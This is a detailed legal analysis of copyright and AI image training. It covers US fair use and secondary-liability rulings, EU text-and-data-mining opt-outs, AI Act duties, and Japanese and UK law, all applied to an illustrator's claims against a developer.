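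This objection is particularly serious for style, because an artist who could defeat fair use by pointing to imitations of her manner might indirectly gain the control over style that courts refuse her. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, describes a brief against the market dilution theory by Authors Alliance, a group that supports fair use for research and creative reuse, which warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A court might later apply the same rule to a human-run writing course that had copied novels for teaching and trained hundreds of rival novelists. The R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) likewise argues that competition is not infringement.

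However, an artist who relies on dilution is suing over the copying of her pictures, not the use of her style, and the developer is asking a court to excuse that copying. Her style matters only to how much damage the copying did. If the developer had learned the same style from pictures it was allowed to copy, she would have no claim, so she would not control the style. This seems a good answer to the objection in principle, but it may make little difference in practice to a developer that cannot imitate her without copying her pictures.

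The theory also requires proof that the copying caused the harm. An illustrator who complains about cheap pictures in general has a difficult case, because the developer could have left her work out and still produced millions of them. Her case is better if clients are buying imitations of her work. Verma and colleagues' estimates suggest that a model needs many pictures in a style before it can imitate that style reliably, so her own pictures may have made those imitations possible. She would still need evidence, such as records of how often users typed her name, or testimony from a publisher that generated its covers instead of commissioning them. The plaintiffs in Kadrey lacked such evidence.

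### Ross on appeal

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court covering Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, affirmed the ruling in Thomson Reuters v. Ross. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it was the first American appeals court to decide whether training an AI system was fair use.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of points of law, known as headnotes. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and several passages that answered it well or badly. The contractor turned thousands of headnotes into questions. The trial judge found that 2,243 of the questions followed the headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

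Ross's customers never saw the headnotes, but the appeals court did not think this made the copying fair. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that Ross had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that she called the use "minimally transformative at best", because training was only a step towards a competing product.

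The decision helps artists rebut the argument that copying becomes harmless when it happens during training. It helps most where a company trains a model on an illustrator's pictures in order to sell illustrations to her clients. But Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative, because it only returned existing passages from court opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect the parties in other AI cases to test how far her reasoning goes. Ross also competed with the service it had copied from, so the case is not a good test of whether a general flood of new works counts as market harm.

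Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect an expression when there are very few ways to express the idea. The objection has some merit for a one-sentence summary of a legal rule, but it will rarely apply to an illustration, because there are many ways to draw a harbour. Judges in California and New York may find the court's reasoning persuasive, but it does not bind them.

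### The motions in the OpenAI litigation

The next important ruling may come from New York, where one federal case combines lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by The New York Times, other news publishers and book authors. Both companies have asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial when the parties do not genuinely dispute the important facts. The news publishers oppose the motions, which were still awaiting a ruling in November 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works.

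The United States government supports the companies. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the Justice Department told Stein that training generative tools on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability for infringement. That position conflicts with much of the Copyright Office's 2025 report. Kang counts 55 other outside groups and individuals who have filed briefs, besides Authors Alliance.

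OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive briefs on 30 October, and Rijo points out that it left out one from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side. The foundation thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. A judge could similarly allow a developer to train on an illustrator's work but not to retrieve one of her pictures and return a close copy. Even if OpenAI won broadly, the question of images would still be open to argument, because a chatbot that answers news questions and an image generator that makes book covers compete in different markets.

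### The artists' case against Stability AI

Andersen v. Stability AI is the case closest to the Lyon illustrator's. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in January 2023. In the October 2023 order that questioned their claims about outputs, Judge Orrick let Andersen pursue her claim that Stability had copied her registered works for training. He dismissed McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims because they had not registered their works. The artists then filed a new complaint that added more plaintiffs, including Greg Rutkowski, and another defendant, Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion.

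Besides challenging the training copies, the artists argue that the trained model is itself an infringing copy, because it contains their pictures in compressed form, and that Stability encouraged other people to infringe by distributing it. They cited a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

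In August 2024 Orrick allowed copyright claims against all four companies to continue. At that stage he had to assume that the artists' factual allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Stable Diffusion contains copies of their pictures or whether the training was fair use. The compression argument may be hard to prove for most pictures. Stability told the Copyright Office that the training set held two billion pictures, and two gigabytes spread over that many is about one byte each, far too little to store a painting. But a model can memorise some of its training pictures, and the artists may be able to show that Stable Diffusion memorised some of theirs.

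The case will not produce a fair use ruling soon. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) describes the timetable that Orrick set on 28 September 2026, over Stability's opposition. Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and both sides' main motions are due by 17 June 2027. Orrick will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the artists can represent a larger class and whether either side should win without a trial. An extension in February 2026 had already moved that hearing from November 2026 to February 2027. Orrick has set no trial date and does not expect to grant further delays. The copyright claims against all four companies remain, as do false endorsement claims against Midjourney.

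The expert reports may matter as much as the legal arguments. Chhabria was willing to accept market dilution as a form of harm but had almost no evidence of it, and the artists can now present evidence of how image generators have affected demand for illustration.

### What the Lyon illustrator could recover

The developer trained its model in the United States, so the illustrator can bring an American claim over the training copies. Her strongest claim concerns the 60 pictures that were on the copyright register before the developer copied them in 2025. If she wins, she can choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of financial loss. These usually range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, but a court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful.

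| Basis | Per work | For 60 works |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $45,000 |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $1.8 million |
| Wilful maximum | $150,000 | $9 million |
| Approximate Bartz settlement rate | $3,000 | $180,000 |

The award depends on the number of works, not the number of copies. If the developer copied one picture for five training runs, the artist would still receive only one award for it. A court might also treat pictures that she published together in one book as a single work, which could sharply reduce the total.

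Infringement is wilful if the developer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. A developer with good reason to rely on fair use has a strong answer to a claim of wilfulness, since experienced judges disagree about the law. The illustrator could point out that she reserved her rights in January 2024, before the developer copied these 60 pictures. Her reservation doesn't by itself defeat fair use in the United States, but the developer would find it harder to say it didn't know she objected.

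The Bartz figure comes from a different situation. Alsup held that training on the books and scanning copies Anthropic had bought were both fair use, but he refused to excuse the more than seven million pirated copies that Anthropic downloaded to build a permanent library. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 eligible books. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. At the maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement, those books could have cost Anthropic about $72 billion.

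The settlement therefore paid for piracy, not for training or imitation. Chhabria treated pirated sources less severely in Kadrey, where he considered the downloading together with its eventual purpose. The illustrator's pictures were openly available on the web, which didn't give the developer permission to copy them but does put it in a better position than Anthropic was in. She could settle for $180,000, but she may recover nothing if her case resembles Kadrey and she can't prove market harm.

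The other 340 pictures are worth much less in court because the artist did not register them in time. Owners can generally claim statutory damages and lawyers' fees only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. The rule applies to foreign artists too, although they can often sue over foreign works without registering them. Registering the other pictures now would put the artist in a better position against the next company that copies them, but it would not let her claim statutory damages for this developer's past copying. Further copying of the same kind by this developer would probably count as part of the original infringement.

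For an unregistered picture, she could claim her actual losses and any of the developer's profits that came from copying it. Her losses might be the fee that a willing buyer would have paid for a training licence. If a court set that fee at $20 a picture, all 340 would bring her $6,800, which wouldn't pay for much of a federal lawsuit. Tracing profits to a few hundred pictures in a collection of billions would be even harder. A court could also order the developer to stop copying. Her claim for the first 150 pictures may be too late, because the developer copied them in 2022 and the time limit for suing is three years. Many courts start the three years only when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it, and she may need to rely on that rule.

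### Whether the developer must delete the pictures if she asks

None of these rulings requires a developer to delete lawfully acquired works because an artist asks. If the copying was fair use, her objection does not make it unlawful. Alsup allowed Anthropic to keep its scans of books it had bought. Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files, but as a term of a private settlement. In Kadrey the developer won, and in Ross the appeals court decided only whether copyright protected the headnotes and whether copying them was fair. The court in Andersen has not reached the question.

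The developer still takes a risk if it refuses. A court that rejects its fair use defence can order the destruction of infringing copies, and possibly of models made from them. If the developer copies her pictures again for its next model after receiving her letter, she will also have better evidence that it acted wilfully.

The developer also should not erase the files as soon as her letter arrives. American courts require a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and the training copies would be central evidence here. The developer can remove all 400 pictures from its training collection and keep a restricted copy for its lawyers until the dispute is over.

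## Honouring training opt-outs where the law makes them binding

An artist's objection can make copying their work for training unlawful in the European Union but not in the United States, where it can still make a developer look reckless. EU law has no general fair use defence, only specific exceptions. The exception that commercial developers rely on stops applying to a work once its rightholder has objected in a suitable form, and much of the argument in Europe has been about which forms are suitable.

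### What Article 4 permits

Training involves copying, so a developer without a licence generally needs an exception (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive contains the exception for text and data mining, which the directive defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations (quoted in Hannes Snellman, *Text and data mining for AI training*).

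The developer must have lawful access to the works. This includes pictures that anyone can open on the web, but not pictures the developer obtained by bypassing a paywall. Article 4 also covers only copies made for mining, so a company could not rely on it to fill an online gallery with the same files.

The developer may keep its copies for as long as the mining requires, and the directive sets no fixed period. French law adds that whoever made the copies must store them securely and destroy them when the mining ends, and German law likewise requires deletion once the copies are no longer necessary. These rules are harder to apply to an AI developer, which may want the same pictures for next year's model, than to a researcher who counts words in old newspapers. If each training run is a separate act of mining, the developer should delete the pictures soon after the run, but if the mining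 lasts as long as the company keeps building models, the developer could keep them for many years.

A rightholder who wants to opt out must reserve her rights expressly, but she does not have to give a reason or prove that training would harm her. The reservation covers her works, not her style, so a developer that honours it may still learn a similar style from other people's pictures.

Research organisations have a separate exception in Article 3, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. This mattered in the first major European case about pictures used for training.

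### What counts as machine-readable

Under the directive, rightholders should reserve their rights in works on the open web in an appropriate manner, "such as machine-readable means". One of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law) mentions both metadata and a website's terms and conditions. Metadata is written for software, but a program that collects millions of pictures a day may be unable to interpret terms and conditions, which are written for people.

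The Hamburg courts considered this problem in Kneschke v. LAION. LAION is a German non-profit that publishes datasets for AI research, including those Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* describes a dataset of more than 5.85 billion pairs of pictures and text. To build it, LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website and used software to check whether the picture matched its description. The website's terms prohibited automated downloading. The published dataset contains links and descriptions, but not the pictures.

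Kneschke lost in September 2024 because the Regional Court decided that LAION could use the research exception. The court held that publishing a free dataset was a non-commercial purpose even if companies later used it commercially, according to the English text of the judgment in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025). It did not have to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid reservation under the general exception, but it suggested that a statement in ordinary language might be machine-readable, Law360 reported.

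The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 but disagreed with the lower court about the reservation. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny* reports that the court found the download lawful under both exceptions, because the agency's declaration was not machine-readable. The court judged this by the software available in 2021, when LAION made the copy, and Kneschke had not shown that such software could reliably interpret the terms. Because language models now read website terms easily, the same declaration might be effective in 2026.

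The case is now before the German Federal Court of Justice, but even a final ruling may not settle much about training. Nägele, Henn and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, point out that both Hamburg courts expressly declined to decide how the law treats AI training that follows the creation of a dataset. A company that uses LAION's links must download the pictures again and needs its own legal basis for those copies. LAION's research exception doesn't pass to a commercial developer along with the dataset.

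Courts elsewhere have differed on whether a reservation written in ordinary language is enough. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* compares two rulings, neither of which was about AI training. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that the law prescribes no single technical standard, but that automated systems must be able to find and process the reservation in practice. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a prohibition in a data policy publicly available on a website. The Amsterdam approach seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because the directive would hardly need to mention machine-readable means if any sentence on a public web page were enough.

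The safest way to opt out at present is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of the site to leave alone. Until recently, an artist who wanted to stop training had to list each company's crawler by name and could easily miss one. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each said they would treat one shared entry in the file as a site's preference about AI training. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) reports that the entry comes from a draft that Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reports that Anthropic will honour it too.

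None of the first three companies honoured the new entry when they announced it. Existing robots.txt rules, even general ones addressed to all crawlers, don't count as the shared preference, so site owners have to add the entry. An artist would be wise to add it now and keep her older rules.

A robots.txt file also applies only to the website where it sits. An illustrator controls the file on her own site but not those on her publisher's site, a social network or a fan's blog. A crawler that finds her picture on the blog may find no objection there. She could argue that she has reserved her rights in the picture wherever it appears, but the developer can answer that it found no machine-readable reservation with the copy it took. Metadata inside the picture file would help, but many sites strip it from uploaded pictures.

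### Advocate General Szpunar's opinion on training

The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether Article 4 covers generative AI. Many developers assume it does because training extracts patterns from works, but others doubt it. *TDM exceptions don't allow all unlicensed AI development* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, argues that the exceptions for text and data mining do not allow every kind of unlicensed AI development.

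The Court's first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google, comes from Hungary. Like Company, which runs news websites, complains that Google's Gemini chatbot used its articles, including one about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. It relies on press publishers' special EU right over online uses of their publications. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it was not claiming copyright in the articles.

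On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the two questions about training, which he considered hypothetical and inadmissible. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives his two reasons. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so it falls outside the right the company relied on. An Advocate General proposes a solution before the judges decide, and they often follow it but don't have to.

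He discussed them anyway, for completeness, and concluded that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. He was writing about language models, but AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) reports that his view extends to images and other content.

Szpunar attached conditions that matter to artists, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *EuGH-Gutachten*. A developer may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or circumvent technical protection, and it must respect reservations. Szpunar accepted robots.txt as a suitable method, along with Google-Extended, the name that site owners use in that file to refuse training by Google. He thought even terms of use could be enough if current crawlers could interpret them reliably. This is close to the Hamburg appeal court's approach, which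 also depends on what software can read.

He also had to consider the three-step test. It limits every copyright exception in EU law, including the one for pastiche, to certain special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably prejudice its owner's legitimate interests. Critics think generative AI fails this test. For example, *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a paper on the Hungarian case, argues that AI outputs can substitute for the original works and so interfere with their normal exploitation. It also argues that applying the mining exception to generative uses is incompatible with the test.

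Szpunar (2026) disagreed in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, finding that the test did not require a narrower reading. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) lists some of the opinion's claims about markets. Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But he thought that negotiating licences one by one would be very costly, and that copyright does not protect anyone from competition as such. Judge Alsup said much the same about competition when he rejected the market dilution argument in Bartz.

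An artist could reply that a rule against "unreasonable prejudice" could cover harm that copyright doesn't normally prevent, especially when a developer used her own works to cause it. The developer's best answer is that an artist who wants to sell training licences can reserve her rights and then charge for permission, so the exception does not take that market away from her. This answer is weaker when the artist had never heard of text and data mining in 2022 and so had not reserved her rights before the copying.

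The evidence on this point is also thin. Schrepel, who approaches the opinion from competition law, counted 34 points that make claims about the market and found that 18 cite no source. He doesn't say these are wrong, and he calls several standard. But most of the discussion is about the press, and a court with good evidence about illustrators' commissions might judge the prejudice differently.

Szpunar warned that he would sometimes give only a provisional view on the hypothetical questions and might refine it in later cases. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026), the Society, a group of scholars, had already urged the Court to be cautious. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026, and AFP expected a judgment within about six months of the opinion. If the judges agree that the training questions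 are inadmissible, the judgment may not address training.

### What the AI Act adds, including for models trained abroad

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law normally governs copying within that country. A developer that downloads French pictures in California and trains a model there can argue that Article 4 is irrelevant because it made no copies in Europe. Szpunar discussed whether EU law can protect works against training outside the Union, but only as a hypothetical question.

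The EU's AI Act deals with the problem by regulating the sale of the model. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting rights reservations made under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. They must also publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's guidelines treat a text-to-image model as general-purpose if training it took enough computing power, so the large image generators should qualify. Someone who makes an adapter from 20 pictures on a home computer uses far too little computing power to become a provider under the guidelines.

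The duties apply to every provider that puts such a model on the EU market. Under Recital 106, they apply wherever the model was trained, so that no company gains an advantage by training in a country with weaker copyright rules. Some lawyers object that a recital cannot create a legal duty and that the EU should not apply its copyright law to copying in California. But Article 53 doesn't limit the required copyright policy to training in Europe, and setting a condition for selling a product is different from claiming that the foreign copying was an infringement. A developer with European customers would take a considerable risk by honouring reservations only on its European servers.

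A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise not to circumvent paywalls or other technical barriers when they crawl the web, and to exclude sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers. They also promise to follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable protocols, take steps against infringing outputs, and give rightholders a contact point for complaints. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by Article 53 but has to show another way of complying.

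The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and, since 2 August 2026, has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office checks whether a provider has a proper policy and has published its summary, but it does not examine the training data work by work. An artist cannot use Article 53 to claim damages for a particular picture.

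The summaries may also be less useful to individual artists than they sound. Szpunar pointed to them when considering how rightholders could check whether a developer had respected their reservations. But for content scraped from the web, the Commission's template asks large providers to list only the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. An illustrator's own website, with a few hundred pictures, is unlikely to be on the list. She may learn that the developer scraped a big portfolio site she uses, but not which pictures it took.

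### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan gives developers more freedom than the EU does. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets people use works, including for commercial data analysis, when the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in them. Enjoyment here means what a reader or viewer normally gets from a work. An artist generally can't end this permission by opting out, but it doesn't cover uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

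Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in March 2024 guidance that training a general AI model usually falls within Article 30-4. But if a developer trains a model further to output the creative expression in its training works, the developer also has a purpose of enjoyment, and the exception no longer applies. The agency said this rule does not prevent a developer from training on a small set of one creator's works to imitate their style, if the works share only that style. If the works also share creative expression, such as a recurring character design, and the developer wants the model to reproduce it, the developer needs permission.

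This distinction is appealing because it separates an adapter built to copy one illustrator from a general model that happened to include her pictures. But it is hard to apply, because someone has to decide whether the way she draws faces is style or shared expression, a line American judges have also struggled to draw. The agency mostly rejected the market dilution argument. In its view, competition from outputs that share only a creator's style does not by itself cause unreasonable prejudice, although some members of the committee behind the guidance thought a flood of such outputs might.

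The agency did give some weight to technical barriers. A developer may cause unreasonable prejudice if it ignores a robots.txt file that blocks training crawlers and there are signs that the site's owner plans to sell a database of the works for data analysis. Most individual artists have no plans to sell such a database.

The Japanese government also released a draft Principle Code for generative AI companies for public comment in December 2025. Under the draft, companies should disclose information about their training data and crawlers, and answer certain requests from rightholders who want to know whether the data included a particular web address. A company that doesn't follow a principle should explain why. The code would not change Article 30-4 or give artists a right to have works deleted, but it could help them find out what a developer had copied.

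As written, UK law is stricter than Japanese or EU law. Its mining exception, which dates from 2014, covers only non-commercial research. So a company that trains a commercial model in Britain on protected pictures generally needs a licence, whether or not the artist has opted out.

In December 2024 the British government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's, and called it its preferred option. Artists and musicians campaigned against the plan. In a progress statement a year later, the government reported that only 3% of those who answered its online questionnaire supported this option, while 88% wanted companies to get licences in all cases. People who feel strongly are more likely to answer such questionnaires, so these figures are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. In March 2026 the government said in a report required by Parliament that it no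 longer preferred the opt-out plan and wanted more evidence before changing the law, so the existing rule stayed in place.

The British rule does little against training abroad. During a trial in London in 2025, Getty Images dropped its claim about Stability AI's training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom.

### The illustrator's 150 earlier and 250 later pictures

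The developer trained its model in the United States, but it may have collected some of the pictures on servers in Europe. Article 4 would apply to those copies.

The 150 pictures from 2022 would probably be lawful copies. They were openly online, and the illustrator did not reserve her rights until January 2024. Her later reservation doesn't make the original copying an infringement, because the exception applied when the developer made the copies.

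The 250 pictures from 2025 are different. If she had reserved her rights in her site's robots.txt file and the developer took the pictures from that site, no exception allowed it to copy them in Europe without her permission. She would not have to prove that the model imitates her or that she lost a commission. If she had reserved her rights only in a sentence on her "About" page, her case would be weaker under the Hamburg appeal ruling, although she could argue that crawlers in 2025 could understand the sentence. For pictures the developer found on other people's sites, the result may depend on those sites' robots.txt files.

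It is less clear whether she can make the developer delete the 150 earlier copies. Article 4 has no rule for objections made after lawful copying. The developer can argue that the law lets it keep the copies for as long as it needs them for mining, and that a dataset would be unmanageable if lawful copies could become unlawful at any time. The illustrator can reply that the exception covers a use only if she has not reserved it, and that she has now reserved the use of keeping her pictures for future models.

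Her argument is much stronger against new training than against keeping old files. Each new training run normally involves more copying, and any copy that the developer makes in Europe after January 2024 needs its own exception. The developer should therefore leave all 400 pictures out of its next model. If it no longer needs the 150 stored copies, it should probably delete them anyway under the rules on retention, apart from any restricted copy that it must preserve as evidence. The case is harder if the developer wants to keep the files only to check that new outputs don't match them, because this use protects her but may not count as mining.

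If the developer made every copy in the United States, she probably has no European copyright claim over the training copies. The AI Act still matters because the developer offers its model in the EU. Under its copyright policy, the developer should have detected a machine-readable reservation and skipped the 250 pictures. But if it released the model before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply with Article 53. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers of these older models also need not retrain them or make them unlearn material where this is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. She can complain to the developer's contact point and tell the AI Office if the developer has no working policy, but the Office has no duty to get her pictures removed.

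## Deciding what a complaint requires for outputs and for the trained model

An artist who complains to a developer has usually found something specific, such as a generated picture that closely resembles one of hers or a downloadable adapter with her name on it. The developer's duties depend partly on who made the item. A developer that makes an infringing copy is liable even if nobody has complained. If a user makes the copy, the developer may be liable for its part in the infringement, but in March 2026 the United States Supreme Court made such liability much harder to prove. A model that produces a near copy of a picture may also contain a copy of it.

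### Who makes the copy

American law doesn't require bad intentions for direct infringement, so a company can infringe the copyright of an artist it has never heard of. But courts do ask whether the company itself caused the copying, a requirement they call volitional conduct. The owner of a copy shop doesn't normally infringe when a customer photocopies a novel. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York similarly held that when customers of the cable company Cablevision recorded television programmes on its servers, the customers made the copies, not the company. The federal appeals court that covers California looks for evidence that a company chose the material, instigated the copying, or controlled it in some way beyond running its website.

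An image developer can argue that its users, like Cablevision's customers, press the button that makes the copy. This argument is stronger if a user uploaded an illustrator's picture and asked for a slightly different version. It is weaker if the user only typed "a harbour at dusk", because Cablevision's customers chose existing programmes and this user hasn't chosen anyone's picture. If the result nearly copies an illustrator's harbour, her composition came from the developer's model, and the user may never have seen it.

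Film studios are testing this question in California. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) concerns pictures of their characters made by Midjourney's generator, and Warner Bros. also sued later. The studios contend that Midjourney itself makes the infringing copies, according to Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*. One of their examples came from the prompt "Superhero fight scene", which doesn't name any character. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying ‘Have It Both Ways’ with AI* (2025) reports that Midjourney replied that its terms of service prohibit users from infringing intellectual property. That answer is reasonable when a user sets out to copy something, but it doesn't help much when a user asks for a generic fight and gets a famous character.

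In May 2026 another federal judge in California refused to dismiss the three studios' similar case against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the claims of direct and secondary infringement survived. The claims concern "near perfect likenesses" of the studios' characters, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The judge decided only that the claims were plausible, so the studios still have to prove them.

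In July 2026, the Munich Regional Court held the American music generator Suno responsible for outputs that reproduced famous songs. GEMA, a society that licenses music for composers and publishers, had brought the case. The prompts gave the lyrics, the title and a general style, but no melody or rhythm. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the court held Suno responsible because it had selected the training data and trained the models that memorised the songs. The same court had ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 over song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that the court held in that case that a simple prompt does not shift liability from the company to the user.

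### What a notice can do after Cox v. Sony

Some users deliberately copy an artist's work with a generator. The artist may then accuse the developer of contributory liability, or responsibility for another person's infringement. For more than 50 years, American appeals courts accepted such a claim if a company knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa (2026) concludes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the Supreme Court seems to have rejected this standard. Under the old rule, a detailed letter from an artist could greatly strengthen her claim because it gave the company the knowledge she had to prove.

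*Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) concerned an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections that people had used to infringe. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion.

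On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or that the service is tailored to it. Inducement means actively encouraging infringement, as file-sharing companies did in an earlier case by promoting their software as a tool for it. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony itself benefited from this rule in 1984, when the Court protected its Betamax video recorder because people could lawfully record programmes to watch later.

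Thomas wrote that knowing about infringement is not enough to make a provider liable, even if it does too little to stop it. A general image generator has lawful uses, so an artist would normally have to prove inducement, and the developer's advertising would matter a great deal. An advertisement inviting users to remake her best-known pictures would be useful evidence, but one inviting them to draw new scenes in her style would only encourage something that copyright allows.

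Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law without good reason. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting. This also requires intent, but a court can sometimes infer intent from a company's knowledge that its help is substantially certain to lead to infringement. In her view, Cox didn't know enough, because each notice identified only an internet connection, not the person who had infringed, and a connection might serve a family or an entire university.

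An image service usually knows much more than Cox did, because it can tell which account sent a request, what the request was and which picture came back. Under Sotomayor's approach, an artist who reported an account for repeatedly copying her work might therefore have a good claim if the developer kept serving that account. But the majority's approach is the law, and under it her notice would not be enough.

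The New York Times and other news publishers dropped their claims that OpenAI had materially contributed to infringement by its users. Judge Stein then refused to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new theories of contributory liability against Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The publishers' fair use dispute with both companies continues separately.

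Midjourney relied on Cox in July 2026, when it asked for judgment on the studios' contributory infringement claim. It argued that there was no evidence it had encouraged users to produce copyrighted material, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios answered in August that their complaints contained many allegations of intent to encourage this, and that the motion didn't address vicarious liability, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). In its reply, Midjourney called the opposition "full of red herrings" and said the studios were relying partly on other people's conduct, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion yet.

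The studios' best evidence of encouragement may be Midjourney's public Explore page. They allege that Midjourney used pictures of their characters there to attract customers, which would be closer to advertising infringement than anything Cox did. However, Sterne Kessler notes that Midjourney placed many outputs on the page automatically, so the company can argue that it never chose to promote those characters. Even if Midjourney wins this motion, the studios can still argue that it made the copies itself.

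Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the people responsible, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. The Supreme Court declined to review this issue in Cox, where the appeals court had found that the internet provider did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement. A company that runs an image generator has much more control than an internet provider, because it can filter both requests and pictures. Direct profit is harder for a little-known illustrator to prove. She would need evidence that copies of her work had attracted paying customers, while Disney can plausibly say that people subscribe to make pictures of Iron Man.

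Two early rulings leave some room for contributory claims. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a case in which authors accused the chipmaker NVIDIA of giving customers scripts to download a dataset that included pirated books. NVIDIA pointed to the lawful uses of its whole AI toolkit, but the court considered only the scripts and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. In the other case, a photographer's company said it had sent Twitter more than 100 takedown notices and that Twitter had ignored them. The court let the company's claims proceed and distinguished Cox, which had at least tried to discourage infringement.

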